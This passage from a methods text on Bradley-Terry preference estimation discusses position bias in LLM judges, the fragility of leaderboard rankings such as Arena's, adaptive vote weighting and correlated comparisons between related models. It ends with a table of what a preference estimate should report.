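D is the share of left choices minus the share of right choices when the options are equally good. For her, D is 0.46, so the estimated weight is about 79% of the true one. Adding a constant for the left side to the log-odds corrects the underestimate, if the assistant recorded which side each plan was on.

Adding terms to a model can make its parameters impossible to identify. In an example from Liu and colleagues' *OSCAR* paper, two model families each supply one judge and one candidate. If the candidates are equally good and the judges are fair, every choice is 50/50. Every choice is also 50/50 if the first candidate is one unit better, the first judge marks down its own family by one unit, and the second judge favours its own family by one unit. No number of judgments from these two judges can distinguish the two explanations, but adding a judge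 from a third family can.

### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards for language models are the most visible use of these methods. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn people's votes into one score per language model. Studies in 2025 and 2026 found several faults in such rankings, and these faults need different corrections.

The order of the replies affects language model judges more than people. On Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government, the model in the first position won 49.94% of decisive votes, according to Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also reports an almost exactly even split for people, but all three language model judges it tested favoured the second reply, one of them more than 60% of the time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating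 Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. The even split among people is reassuring about which models rank higher. However, the split would also be even if some voters favoured the first reply and equally many favoured the second, and this would still shrink the gaps between the models' scores.

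Correcting for the order in which answers are shown can change which model ranks first. In a reanalysis of older judgments by language models, *OSCAR* found that adding a position term reduced the prediction error (log loss) on held-out judgments by 14–23% across four datasets. On one dataset, GPT-4 replaced claude-v1 in first place, which agrees with human votes.

A few votes can also decide the top rank. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the most influential votes, removed them and refitted the scores. Removing just two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. To change the top model, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, had to remove five of 57,477 votes or reverse three.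 On MT-Bench, which uses expert annotators, they had to remove 92 of 3,355.

These results show the problem with publishing a rank without its uncertainty, not that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. A few carefully selected votes will reverse any near-tie, but in the same study randomly selected changes barely affected the overall ranking. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the two models to swap places with confidence intervals that did not overlap, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average.

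The published uncertainty may be too small. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), Arena's data do not identify voters, and one person may have voted several times. Outside researchers therefore can't group the votes by person. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own intervals, which treat votes as independent.

The effect of presentation on votes is harder to correct, because it may not be an error. In about 127,000 French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that using more bold text (by one standard deviation) was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and a more varied vocabulary with 17% higher odds. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But the adjusted ranking did not clearly agree better with outside measures of ability, and a longer answer may be more complete. The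 researchers recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right because we don't know whether the bold text misled voters or helped them.

Adaptively collected votes need a correction to the estimate. Platforms show some pairs more often than others, for instance to separate the leading models, and a misspecified model fits those pairs best. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 votes on ten models under four rules for choosing pairs. They measured coverage against the scores that fit best when every pair counts equally. The table gives the lowest coverage of nominal 90% intervals for any pair of models.

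| How the platform chose pairs | Unweighted votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the five leading models | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly close contests | 50% | 87% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |

Like Roy and colleagues' safeguard, the weighted method gives more weight to votes on pairs the platform rarely shows. It divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that pair, so the platform must record those probabilities and give every pair some chance of being chosen. The method still estimates the best fit of a model that may be wrong.

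The remaining uncertainty can be large. Sargent and colleagues report that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's plausible ranks ranged from 1 to 29.

Comparisons between related models show most clearly why widening the intervals is not enough. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores implied. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. This is probably because near-copies share most of their quirks, so the comparison depends on the few things that differ.

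Overall, the variance of the votes was 1.71 times what the model predicted. Widening every interval by √1.71, or about 1.3, would allow for that on average. But Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. That gap is about eight standard errors of the direct result, so an interval 1.3 times wider would still be far too narrow to cover it.

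Bakshi and colleagues add four to six parameters to account for how closely two models are related and how often people call a tie. On held-out votes, this roughly halves the error in the odds between related models but hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. The correction therefore matters for measuring how much a lab's new version has improved, but not for identifying the best model. The gain may not last, because when the researchers applied the fitted correction to later releases, the improvement in those odds was too small to establish.

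### What to report

A preference estimate should come with enough information for readers to judge which of these faults it might have. The ten volunteers' result, for example, could come with this statement.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The estimate | The group prefers the faster plan by 0.85 units, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.8. |
| The response model | Bradley-Terry, with one reward difference for everyone and an interval that allows for correlation within each person's answers. |
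| The source of β | We fixed β at 1. It sets the unit, so 0.85 means that the group picks the faster plan 70% of the time. |
| The choice of questions | We chose one trade-off in advance, asked everyone about it ten times and alternated the sides. |
| The checks | People differed 3.7 times as much as independent answers would. We asked no easy questions, so we could not measure lapses. |
| Rival models | The difference is 0.96 if people lapse on a tenth of questions, and 1.2 for a typical person if preferences vary. |

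Listing the checks the developer did not run is as useful as listing those that found nothing. If the questions were adaptive, the statement should also give the rule for choosing them and their range of difficulty, since both affect which estimate a wrong model converges to. An estimate like this one, based on repeated questions about a single trade-off, provides little information about larger or smaller differences.

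The developer should choose rival models that a sceptical reader might propose, and say whether any of them would change the decision. Here the faster plan is better under all three models. If its price rose by an amount worth one unit of reward, the cheaper plan would be better under the pooled estimate and the lapse model, but the model with varied preferences would imply that a typical person would still pay for the faster one. The developer could ask easy questions to measure how often the volunteers lapse, and recruit more volunteers to measure how much preferences vary. Until then, the developer should report both recommendations and the assumption behind each.
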